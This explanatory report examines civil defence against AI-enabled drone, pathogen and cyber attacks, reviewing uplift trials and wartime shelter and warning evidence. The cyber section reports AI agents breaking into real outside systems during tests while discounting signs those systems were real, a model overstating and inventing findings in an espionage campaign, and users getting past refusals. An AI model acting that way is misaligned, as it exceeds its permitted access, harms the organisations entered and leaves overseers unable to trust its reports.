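# Civil defence against AI-enabled mass attacks

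## What is civil defence, and what would it have to do against AI-enabled attacks?

Civil defence is the non-military effort to keep a population alive and supplied when it is attacked. It includes sirens, shelters, evacuation, fire-fighting, rescue, first aid, and restoring water and electricity. Governments began to organise it after the First World War, in which German airships and later bombers raided British towns, and it became widespread once they faced the threat of nuclear weapons. After the Cold War, the same organisations turned mostly to floods, accidents and other peacetime emergencies, often under the name of civil protection.

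An AI-enabled attack is one that AI makes easier, cheaper, faster or larger, whether or not AI carries it out. A mass drone raid, the release of an engineered pathogen and a cyberattack on many systems at once could all be AI-enabled. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success compared with the tools already available. The size of the uplift today is a separate question from what would protect the victims.

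Civil defence is an old form of what *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls adaptation: measures that reduce the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. The paper calls for adaptation because, it argues, restricting what AI systems can do will become less feasible as more organisations become able to build them. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the firm Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

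### Civil, active and passive defence

UK Parliament's *Civil Defence Act 1948* (1948), no longer in force, defined civil defence as any measures "not amounting to actual combat" that protected against a hostile attack by a foreign power or reduced its effect, whether taken before, during or after the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) factsheet *Civil Defence in International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines civil defence by the tasks people carry out, whatever organisation they belong to. The fifteen tasks include warning, evacuation, managing shelters and blackouts, rescue, medical care, fire-fighting, decontamination, emergency housing and supplies, and urgent repair of public utilities. They are meant to protect civilians from "hostilities or other disasters", help them recover from the immediate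 effects, and provide the conditions for survival.

The wider wording suits the attacks considered here because the attacker may be a terrorist group, not a foreign power. In the early weeks of an outbreak, nobody may know whether a state, a small group or nature caused it, and patients will need hospital beds whatever the cause.

A second distinction, from military doctrine, is between active defence, which stops an attack before it reaches people, and passive defence, which reduces the harm from attacks that nobody stops. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Doctrine for the Unified Defense of the United States Against Air Attack* (1982) classed fighters, interceptor missiles, anti-aircraft guns and electronic countermeasures as active air defence. Passive air defence was everything else that minimises the effects of an air attack, such as cover, camouflage, dispersion and protective construction.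 The distinction applies fairly well to computers, where blocking an intrusion is active defence and keeping a spare copy of the data offline is passive. It applies badly to disease, because a pathogen that is already passing from person to person can't be intercepted the way an aircraft can. The nearest equivalent to interception is catching the plotter before the release.

Civil defence is nearly all passive, and there is a legal reason to keep it that way. The ICRC notes that civil defence workers lose their special protection in war if they commit acts harmful to the enemy, although they may carry light weapons to keep order or defend themselves. A volunteer crew that shot down drones would be doing air defence and would presumably lose that protection. Passive and active defence still depend on each other. In American doctrine, the tactical warning that alerts the armed forces also goes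 to the civil defence authorities, so the same radar picture serves both gunners and civilians taking shelter.

### The tasks, in order

Defence starts well before an attack and continues long after it. The first task is denial, which means keeping dangerous materials, tools and access out of the wrong hands, or making their use too risky. Bernardi and colleagues call this avoidance and note that it works either by making the act more difficult or by making punishment credible. The Protocol's fifteen tasks don't include denial, since police, customs officers and private companies do most of it, but all the later work has to deal with the attacks that denial fails to prevent.

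Next the defender has to detect the attack, with a radar, a laboratory test or a network alarm. Detection includes judging whether the signal really is an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff placed an assessment step between spotting an object and notifying anyone, to tell hostile aircraft from friendly ones. Doctors face the same problem when a new disease resembles influenza, and engineers face it when an intrusion looks like an ordinary fault. Nobody can warn the public until this judgement is made. Active defence, where it exists, happens at about this point.

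The remaining tasks are to shield people, treat them and restore services. Shielding means putting a barrier between people and the harm, such as a shelter or respirator, or evacuating them. Treatment ranges from digging people out of rubble to giving them drugs and intensive care. Restoring services such as power, water, hospitals and payments can take longer than all the other tasks combined.

### Three attacks from the victim's side

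People in a city under drone attack usually learn of it from a siren or phone alert minutes before the explosions. The drones may form a swarm, in which they coordinate with one another, or a salvo, in which operators fly or program each one separately. This difference matters to air defence crews but hardly affects people sheltering in the city. If more drones arrive than the defence can engage at once, the defence is saturated and the excess drones get through. Blast, fragments and fire cause damage where each drone lands, but the next street may be untouched. Rescuers can start within the hour, and ambulances can take the injured to hospitals that still have staff, beds and electricity. The raid is over by morning, though another may follow the next night.

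A transmissible pathogen is detected much later. The first people infected feel well enough to work and travel, and the first patients may have the same fever and cough as many others in the waiting room. Days or weeks pass before a laboratory identifies something new, and by then the infection may be in several countries. No district is known to be safe, and nobody can sound an all-clear. Doctors and nurses catch the disease too, which leaves fewer people to treat patients. The outbreak shrinks only when the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, falls below 1. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, use an engineered virus released by terrorists as an example of a "cascading" risk, which grows through many moderate steps.

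A mass cyberattack disrupts services before it physically harms anyone. Card terminals stop working, a hospital loses its records and diverts ambulances, a waterworks loses control of its pumps, and the power goes out. Physical harm comes later, to people who depend on those services, such as a patient on a ventilator at home or one whose dialysis clinic has no clean water. The damage follows shared software and suppliers more than geography, so two distant towns may lose services together while a town between them is unaffected. Bernardi and colleagues describe such an attack as a chain from the use of AI, to an initial harm (infrastructure goes offline), to an impact (people die, the economy suffers). The initial harm and the impact are almost simultaneous in a drone attack, but in a cyberattack they may be hours or days apart, and most of what civil defence can do happens in that time.

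### How warning time, reach and duration set the priorities

| Attack | Warning | Reach | Duration | Tasks that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm or salvo | Minutes | The places hit | Hours for one raid, months for a campaign | Warn, shield, treat |
| Transmissible pathogen | None at release; people notice after days or weeks | Potentially everywhere | Months or years | Deny, detect, shield, treat |
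| Mass cyberattack | Often none | Everyone who relies on the failed systems | Hours to weeks | Deny, detect, restore services |

Warning time determines what must be prepared before an attack. With five minutes' notice, people can walk down to a cellar, but they cannot build one or cross a city to reach one, so how much a drone alert helps depends on how near the shelter is. With weeks of notice, a government can distribute respirators it already owns and start making more. Early detection is important against a pathogen because a warning is much less useful once most of the infections have happened.

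How widely an attack spreads determines who can help. After a raid on one city, neighbouring cities can send fire engines, surgeons and transformers. In a pandemic the neighbours need their own ventilators, and in a cyberattack on widely used software every victim calls the same few specialists at once. Mutual aid therefore fails in the most widespread attacks, and local stocks and the ability to work without outside help have to take its place.

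What shielding requires depends on how long it must last. People sheltering underground for a few hours need a solid ceiling and a lavatory. People avoiding infection for several months must be willing to continue, and they need food deliveries, wages and schooling, but many of the workers who supply these cannot stay at home. Similarly, a hospital generator with two days of fuel is ample protection against a one-day power cut but gives very little against one that lasts two weeks.

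### An arithmetic of deaths

The measures are so different that some common accounting helps to compare them. A simple one is:

deaths = attacks launched × share not stopped × people exposed × chance that an exposed person dies

"People exposed" is the number of people endangered by each attack that gets through. In an invented example, an enemy launches 200 drones at a city and the defence stops 80 per cent of them, so 20 per cent, or 40 drones, arrive. Each one endangers 50 people, each of whom has a 2 per cent chance of dying. The expected toll is 200 × 0.2 × 50 × 0.02 = 40 deaths.

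Halving any one factor cuts the deaths to 20. This happens if the enemy can launch only 100 drones, if the defence stops 90 per cent of the drones, if evacuation cuts the number of people in danger from 50 to 25, or if shelters and surgery bring the chance of dying down to 1 per cent. Halving two factors leaves 10 deaths, and halving all four leaves 2.5.

Raising the interception rate, the share of incoming weapons that active defence stops, from 80 to 90 per cent halves the deaths because half as many weapons get through. Raising it from 90 to 95 per cent halves them again, although the gain is only half as large in percentage points. A fall from 95 to 90 per cent doubles the deaths. *Defense in depth*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, draws the same conclusion about any layers of defence that multiply together. Halving the risk that gets past one layer halves the total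 risk, however large or small that layer's risk was to begin with.

Multiplication is also a reason to spread money across layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort defences into prevention, response and resilience, and find that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three. They were writing about human extinction, where resilience means that some group of survivors can rebuild, so their categories do not match the tasks of a city's civil defence. The same arithmetic applies, though. If the cheapest measures in each layer come first and later ones cost more, a budget spent entirely on interceptors, or entirely on shelters, misses cheaper measures in other layers.

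The same factors need some interpretation for other attacks. With a pathogen, the people exposed are those it infects, so respirators, clean air and quarantine reduce their number, and drugs reduce their chance of dying. With a cyberattack, the people exposed are those who cannot do without the service that failed. Their chance of dying rises with every hour of the outage, so repair crews save lives by restoring the service sooner.

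The first two factors in the formula are not independent, because a large enough attack saturates the defence. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the defence in the example can engage exactly 160 drones and never misses. If 200 drones attack, 40 get through. If 400 attack, 240 get through, so doubling the raid multiplies deaths by six, from 40 to 240. AI is most worrying where it makes attacks numerous enough to overwhelm a defence that could cope with fewer.

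Disease also compounds, and this can favour the defender. Starting from one case, a reproduction number of 2 leads to 1,024 new infections in the tenth round of transmission. Reducing that number by a quarter, to 1.5, leads to about 58. A modest measure that acts on every round of transmission can therefore prevent more infections than a stronger one that acts only once.

### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

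The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, covers similar ground under the heading of societal resilience: the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Measures that resist make a shock less likely or less severe before it happens. Absorbing one means keeping critical functions going while it lasts, recovery means getting back to normal, and adaptation means changing the system so that the next shock does less damage. The categories overlap, and a single measure can belong to several of them. The examples for biological and chemical attacks and for cyberattacks are these:

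| | Biological and chemical attacks | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; identity checks on customers | Multi-factor authentication; regular searches for weaknesses to patch |
| Absorb | Contact tracing, quarantine, early detection networks | Dividing networks into sections; automatic shutdown of infected systems while backups carry the critical work |
| Recover | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment | Rebuilding systems from offline backups without paying a ransom |
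| Adapt | Stronger international biosecurity governance | Incentives for security measures; reporting of incidents to qualified bodies |

The table omits drones because the report covers general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. Bengio and colleagues state that the examples come from precedents without AI, and they found little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-related harms. This matters more for some rows than for others. An antibiotic works the same way on a bacterium that AI helped to produce, and an offline backup is just as useful if an AI system wrote the malicious code. The precedents are weaker guides to how much is needed and how quickly. A stockpile that was large enough for one outbreak may not be large enough for two, and monthly patching is fast enough only if attackers need more than a month.

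Recovery is also difficult because services depend on one another, as Bengio and colleagues illustrate with Hurricane Sandy. After the storm struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights continued to run late because road and rail delays stopped airline staff from getting to work. A plan to restore a hospital after a cyberattack likewise has to cover its water supply, its payroll and the trains its nurses take to work.

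Measuring a country's readiness has proved difficult. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) start from the usual definition of risk as likelihood and severity. They propose indicators of a society's vulnerability and its capacity to cope in the immediate aftermath and adapt over the longer term. For a biological attack, these include population density, stocks of medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests) and screening of DNA orders. For a cyberattack, they include dependence on digital services, the supply of security professionals and how quickly organisations install patches.

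When they tried the method on Australia, they found useful detail in a public index of health security but no comparable index for cybersecurity. They could identify gaps, for instance in medical stockpiles and supply chains, but could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had neither a defined ideal nor scores from other countries to compare it with.

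## How much does AI add to these attacks today?

AI currently adds most to cyberattacks, because models can carry out much of an intrusion themselves. In biology, models greatly improve what a novice can work out on a computer, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, they helped only a little. In drone warfare, published evidence shows AI steering single drones and small groups, but not yet large swarms.

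AI mainly affects the first two factors in the deaths formula. It can raise the number of attacks launched, by making more people capable of an attack or by letting each attacker mount more of them. It can also raise the share not stopped, if attacks outpace the defender's response or defeat a known defence.

### Biology: from answers to laboratory work

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Models can now do more than answer questions. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that need both biology and programming, the leading models match or exceed the human experts who tried them. But the models do all of these tasks alone and on a computer.

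Researchers test whether the knowledge reaches people who lack it through uplift trials, in which one group has AI and a comparison group does not. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems relevant to biosecurity, the longest of which allowed 13 hours. Novices who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better still, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

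*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory how much AI helps novices. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time, with the safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no human teacher. Their tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

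Only nine people completed the three core tasks, 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which 68.8 per cent of the AI group managed against 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

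That range runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial could not narrow it because so few people succeeded. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not have a very large effect, but weak evidence that they had no effect.

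Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why models that outscore virologists did so little for beginners. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image.

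A simpler part of the explanation is that the models were often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 members of the AI group as getting a planning step right, which they could do entirely on a computer, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had taken a workable plan into the laboratory. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the earlier count. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. It could not determine whether the people with bad plans would have succeeded with good ones, and only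 a new trial with current models would show how much the better advice helps.

There is reason to think such a trial would find more uplift, though perhaps not an enormous amount. On *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests whether models can design a complete and workable laboratory experiment, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 per cent overall. Given ten attempts at each of 50 planning tasks, it still failed 14 of the tasks. Some failures were only gaps in documentation. But a failed plan usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already understood the experiment could see what was wrong with it. Ten attempts are therefore much less useful to a novice, who can't tell which one to use.

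### Is skill the real barrier?

The sceptics' main argument is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily write down. If so, better answers from a chatbot will not turn a beginner into a weapons maker. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. People learn manual techniques in days or weeks and can follow a routine procedure reliably within months, but diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. The three researchers argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

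The laboratory trial gives some support to each side. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, well above what the researchers had expected of beginners. Yet hardly anyone finished the sequence, and the trial was easier than real life. Participants had an equipped laboratory, materials and separate tasks that they never had to combine into one project. An attacker would have to find the equipment and materials (companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious customers), work without being noticed, and deliver the result. Trials of this kind do not measure those steps, and AI may help much less with them.

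Forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* imply a similar view. The forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Those figures are consistent if, for instance, novices account for a quarter of the risk to begin with and the rest comes from people who don't need a chatbot to teach them laboratory work. Multiplying the novices' quarter by five gives 1.25, and the unchanged three quarters bring the total to 2.

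### Help for people who already have skill

Skilled users are harder to study, and most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two capability levels: CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, places the model at CB-1 rather than CB-2 because its failures limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. In June, Anthropic said that whether Claude Mythos 5 reached CB-2 was "much less clear" than for previous models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

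The newest such test is on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's results. Expert teams worked with the model on one of two scenarios, about either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. It seems to save experts a lot of time without supplying the judgement they would need for something new. Mowshowitz accepts the company's conclusion but doubts that its method would warn of a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

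*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes the company's account of five real cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have contributed to weapons. Such research isn't proof of a weapons programme, but the cases suggest that the users to watch may be trained people, whom the trials with novices leave out.

For now, AI probably adds to the biological threat mainly by increasing the number of capable attackers, with the largest gains for people who already have a laboratory and some training. A novel weapon would also change the later factors in the formula, because existing vaccines and drugs might not work against it.

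### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack needs no laboratory or deliveries, so a model that can write and run code can do more of the work. Anthropic tests whether its models can write exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. In June, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the company's Opus 4.8 on such tests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, and the version for general release had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had yet released. Within weeks, Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that the company reported. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, but a mass attack could do a lot of damage through ordinary flaws that organisations have not patched.

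The best controlled trial found that AI added much less. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people hacking exercises between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. The exercises included three complete attacks, from first access to final goal. AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical training. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them to get started and keep going.

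The trial is of limited use to defenders now. It used models from 2025, whose safeguards led them to refuse requests from half of the people with AI, and 40 per cent of those people had to try three or more times to get past a refusal. More importantly, the trial measured people who consulted a model. An agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions by itself, can attempt the intrusion while its owner does something else.

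Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyber operations, according to AI companies' own security analyses. Anthropic described the best-known case in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that the company judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the human operators had to check its results.

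In 2026 the laboratories' own agents accidentally provided further evidence. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information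 Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor.

No one had ordered these agents to harm the organisations they entered. The agents were only trying to finish a test, but they got past some real defences, which weakens the sceptical argument that models succeed only in artificial exercises. The incidents do not show how many better-protected systems would have kept the agents out.

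A stronger sceptical point is that an attacker who gets into a network still has much to do before anyone is hurt. To interrupt a water supply, for example, the attacker has to understand the particular plant, and its staff may be able to run it by hand. These obstacles probably protect many physical systems, but a mass attack can also cause harm by hitting many targets. If AI agents let one group attack hundreds of hospitals and their suppliers at once, the combined damage can be severe even if each intrusion is unsophisticated.

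AI raises the number of cyberattacks each attacker can launch. It also raises the share that get through, by shortening the time it takes to exploit a newly discovered flaw. Defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws, and the net effect depends on how quickly they install the fixes.

### Drones

Three kinds of autonomy matter in these attacks. Target recognition software picks out a vehicle or a building in the drone's video. Terminal guidance steers the drone on the last stretch of its flight, after a person has chosen the target. Group coordination lets drones in a salvo act together as a swarm.

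Terminal guidance has the clearest effect on defence. Many defences jam the radio link between pilot and drone, and a drone that steers itself in the final approach no longer needs that link. Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), put the success rate of Ukrainian drones at 10 to 20 per cent under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation. These are battlefield figures for short-range drones, so they do not transfer directly to raids on cities, but they illustrate how AI can raise the share not stopped even if the number of drones stays the same.

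Group coordination is at an earlier stage. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, reported in late 2025 that Ukrainian units had used swarm software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time. These count as small swarms under the site's definition, which requires at least three drones. Ukraine's "Spider Web" raid on Russian air bases in June 2025 used over 100 drones but relied heavily on human direction, so it counts as a salvo rather than a swarm.

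The main obstacle to true drone swarms is that conditions change during an attack. In a Chinese test in 2022, dozens of drones found their way through a bamboo forest, but the obstacles were stationary and nobody was attacking the drones. In combat, drones must keep exchanging data while an enemy jams them, and must respond to things their programmers did not foresee. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief that the components existed but nobody had yet combined them into a true swarm. Mike Studeman, a retired American rear admiral, thought true swarms "probably a bridge too far today" for complex operations. Both expected progress, and the American research agency DARPA has spoken of swarms of up to 1,000 armed drones by 2027. These judgements are a year old and the field is moving fast, so they are better read as a minimum than as the present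 state of the art.

Drones can seriously threaten a city without AI. In July 2025 Robert Brovdi, the head of Ukraine's drone forces, told NATO commanders that he knew of no member country able to defend its cities against 200 to 300 Shahed long-range attack drones a day. A raid on that scale depends far more on industrial production than on clever software. Joey Gagnard, a former US Army warrant officer, made a similar point about terrorism, telling The Cipher Brief that an attack on American infrastructure would not need very smart drones.

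Sceptics can fairly conclude that AI adds little where cheap, simple drones already overwhelm the defence. It adds more where skill is scarce. If each drone needs a trained pilot, attackers can launch only as many drones at a time as they have pilots. Autonomy removes that limit, so a few people could attempt a raid that once took a military unit, although they would still have to buy the drones, arm them and bring them within range.

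### How long before anyone can use the same models?

Much of the protection against misuse depends on the developer's control of its model. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing defensive or medical work can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A developer can also watch for suspicious use and close accounts. None of this works with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can run it on their own machines, where nobody monitors them, and remove its safeguards with further training.

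The gap between the best open-weight and closed models therefore gives defenders a rough idea of how much time they have. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated in early December that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public release, judging by general benchmarks. In October, the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap of six to seven months in cyber abilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

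Neither estimate covers biology. If biology followed the same pattern, an open-weight model would match Mythos 5 between September 2026 and January 2027. Anthropic thought that, without its safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Benchmarks can overstate how close two models are in practical use, so these dates are a guide to when defenders should be ready, not a prediction.

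Companies' tests before release may do little to slow the growth in AI's help to attackers. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's new model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same Chinese series. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. The comparison is reasonable for a single release, because a model that adds nothing to what people can already get does little extra harm. But over many releases, the total help available to an attacker can keep growing even if each model is only slightly more helpful than the last.

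A lag of three to seven months is long enough for a well-run organisation to patch its software, or for a government to warn hospitals about a new kind of intrusion, but far too short to build shelters or a large stockpile of respirators. Governments that want them have to order them before anyone has shown that the threat is real.

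## Have shelters, warnings and evacuation saved lives in war?

The best evidence on shelters and warnings comes from air attacks on cities in Germany, Britain, Ukraine and Israel. People who reached a solid shelter in time were much less likely to die than those who did not. Warnings get people moving, but they help only if people have somewhere to go and keep responding to them. The number of lives saved is harder to estimate because nobody can know how many people would have died in the same raids without sirens and shelters.

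### Germany's preparations and the mass raids

From April to July 1945, American investigators toured German cities to find out how civil defence had coped and what the United States could learn from it, and published their findings in the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Civilian Defense Division Final Report* (1945). Germany had started early, with a national air-raid protection law in 1935. Its system relied on "self-protection", in which householders learned to put out small fires and work with their neighbours under a warden, and called for help only when the job was too big for them.

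The investigators concluded that the Germans had planned for fairly small raids. Allied raids later grew large enough to overwhelm a city's fire and rescue services. Neighbours can help if one house is burning, but not if the whole street is. No city could permanently keep enough crews for raids of that size, so the investigators recommended mobile reserves under national control, with fire-fighters close enough to arrive within an hour.

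Even so, the investigators thought that conditions in Hamburg, Berlin and Cologne would have been "hopeless beyond description" without the civil defence forces. This is an informed judgement, but they did not estimate how many deaths those forces prevented. The German records they collected show about 100,000 people killed in 1943 and 144,000 in 1944, while the weight of bombs roughly quadrupled. On these figures, deaths per ton fell by more than half, but this is weak evidence that the shelters worked. The investigators warned against comparing the two sets of figures, because they covered different territories and came from different sources. German officials also tended to understate the deaths.

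Germany was slow to build shelters. It built few large public ones before 1940, and a typical later one in Hamburg, a concrete block for 1,300 people with walls and a roof about seven feet thick, took at least nine months to build and cost about $215 a person. Officials in Munich and Augsburg thought their cities were too far from Allied airfields to face serious bombing, so they built too few shelters and started too late. Most Germans never had access to a really safe public shelter and relied on their cellars. One bomb went through the roof of a large shelter in Cologne and killed everyone inside, and by the end of the war even twelve feet of concrete was no longer guaranteed protection.

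### The Hamburg firestorm

In late July and early August 1943, British and American bombers attacked Hamburg repeatedly. The fires merged into a firestorm, a fire so large that it creates its own gale. German records show that 45,000 people were killed across the country in July, up from 9,100 in June. The Strategic Bombing Survey attributed the increase to Hamburg.

Almost everyone in Hamburg's adequate shelters survived, according to *Efficacy of bomb shelters*, a Southern Medical Journal review of the original data, although many people later believed that everyone in the city's shelters had died. *Appendixes 8 Through 19 to the Hamburg Police President's Report* (Miller, 1968), an English edition of the city's own records, similarly reports that very few people died in purpose-built shelters, or in other shelters that people could leave early for somewhere safe. Where people did die in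 shelters, the German doctors blamed carbon monoxide, though Miller notes that later explanations put more weight on heat.

A policeman's report in the same records describes about 150 people sheltering in a cellar on the Fruchtallee, a street in Hamburg, on the first night of the raids. When the police first checked, the second storey was burning but the cellar seemed safe, so they told people to stay. Later the ceiling grew hot, smoke came through the vents and the emergency exit caught fire, and the police led people out towards a railway station. The cellar had protected them from the bombs, but they would probably have suffocated if they had stayed much longer.

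These sources are good evidence that people could survive a firestorm, but weaker evidence of how likely they were to survive. If an "adequate" shelter means one whose occupants lived, it is circular to say that adequate shelters saved lives. Miller's category of purpose-built shelters avoids this problem because it depends on what the builders intended before the raid. The police also ran the city's civil defence, so they had an interest in the answer, and Miller thought that much of the material served to show that Hamburg had prepared adequately.

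Hamburg's authorities had worked on blacking out windows, protecting people from poison gas and blast, and making shelters comfortable before they recognised fire as the main danger. Germany issued 12 million gas masks to civilians, but its investigators never confirmed any use of poison gas in the raids. The masks may have been a reasonable precaution, but they did not protect people from the carbon monoxide and heat in the cellars.

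### Light shelters and evacuation in Britain

Germany tried to build shelters that could take a direct hit. Britain built lighter ones that could withstand incendiaries and a 250-kilogram bomb landing 20 feet away. Families had steel Anderson shelters or portable Morrison shelters, and there were brick shelters in the streets. More than 150,000 Londoners regularly sheltered in the deep Underground stations.

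Light shelters have two advantages when warning is short. People can have one at home, and a direct hit kills one family instead of several hundred people. The Strategic Bombing Survey did not decide which policy was better and called for more research. Total deaths can't show which was better either, because far more bombs fell on Germany than on Britain.

Evacuation protects people from direct hits by moving them away. Britain moved about 1.5 million people, mostly children, out of its cities in September 1939, but many went home when the expected bombing did not come, and were there when it began the following year. Germany evacuated mothers, young children and old people, and assigned each threatened district a reception area in a distant part of the country. Essential workers had to stay.

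The German plan worked reasonably well for the numbers it was designed for, although parents quarrelled with the Nazi party over religious teaching in the evacuated schools and the long distances made the scheme hard to run. It collapsed towards the end of the war, when bombing had disrupted the railways, made huge numbers of people homeless and filled the reception areas. The American investigators found the counts of evacuees too unreliable to use, so they did not estimate how many lives the plan saved. Evacuation must have saved some, since a child in an unbombed village was safer than one in Hamburg. But it depends on safe places with spare beds, and on people's willingness to stay there for months without seeing any bombs.

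### Ukraine: what happens when the alert sounds

The most detailed evidence on warnings comes from Ukraine. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) combined records of 3,256 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022 with anonymous location data from about 17 million devices, roughly 60 per cent of those in the country.

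The researchers could not sound alerts at random as an experiment during a war, so they relied on the fact that residents can't foresee the exact minute of an alert. For each alert, they compared how far phones moved in the ten minutes before it and in the thirty minutes after. Movement was steady beforehand and rose sharply afterwards. If people had been reacting to something else, such as distant explosions, they would probably have started moving earlier.

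The researchers estimated how much casualties fell in the early months as movement after alerts rose, and applied that relationship to the whole period. They concluded that people's response to the alerts had prevented 1,617 casualties compared with no movement, or 1,269 if people would have taken some shelter anyway.

These numbers equal 45 and 35 per cent of the casualties that occurred, which is the source of the study's headline result. The share of casualties prevented is smaller. If 100 people became casualties and alerts spared another 45, there would have been 145 without the alerts, so the response prevented 45 out of 145, or 31 per cent. The lower estimate gives 26 per cent, which is still a large effect for a phone app and sirens.

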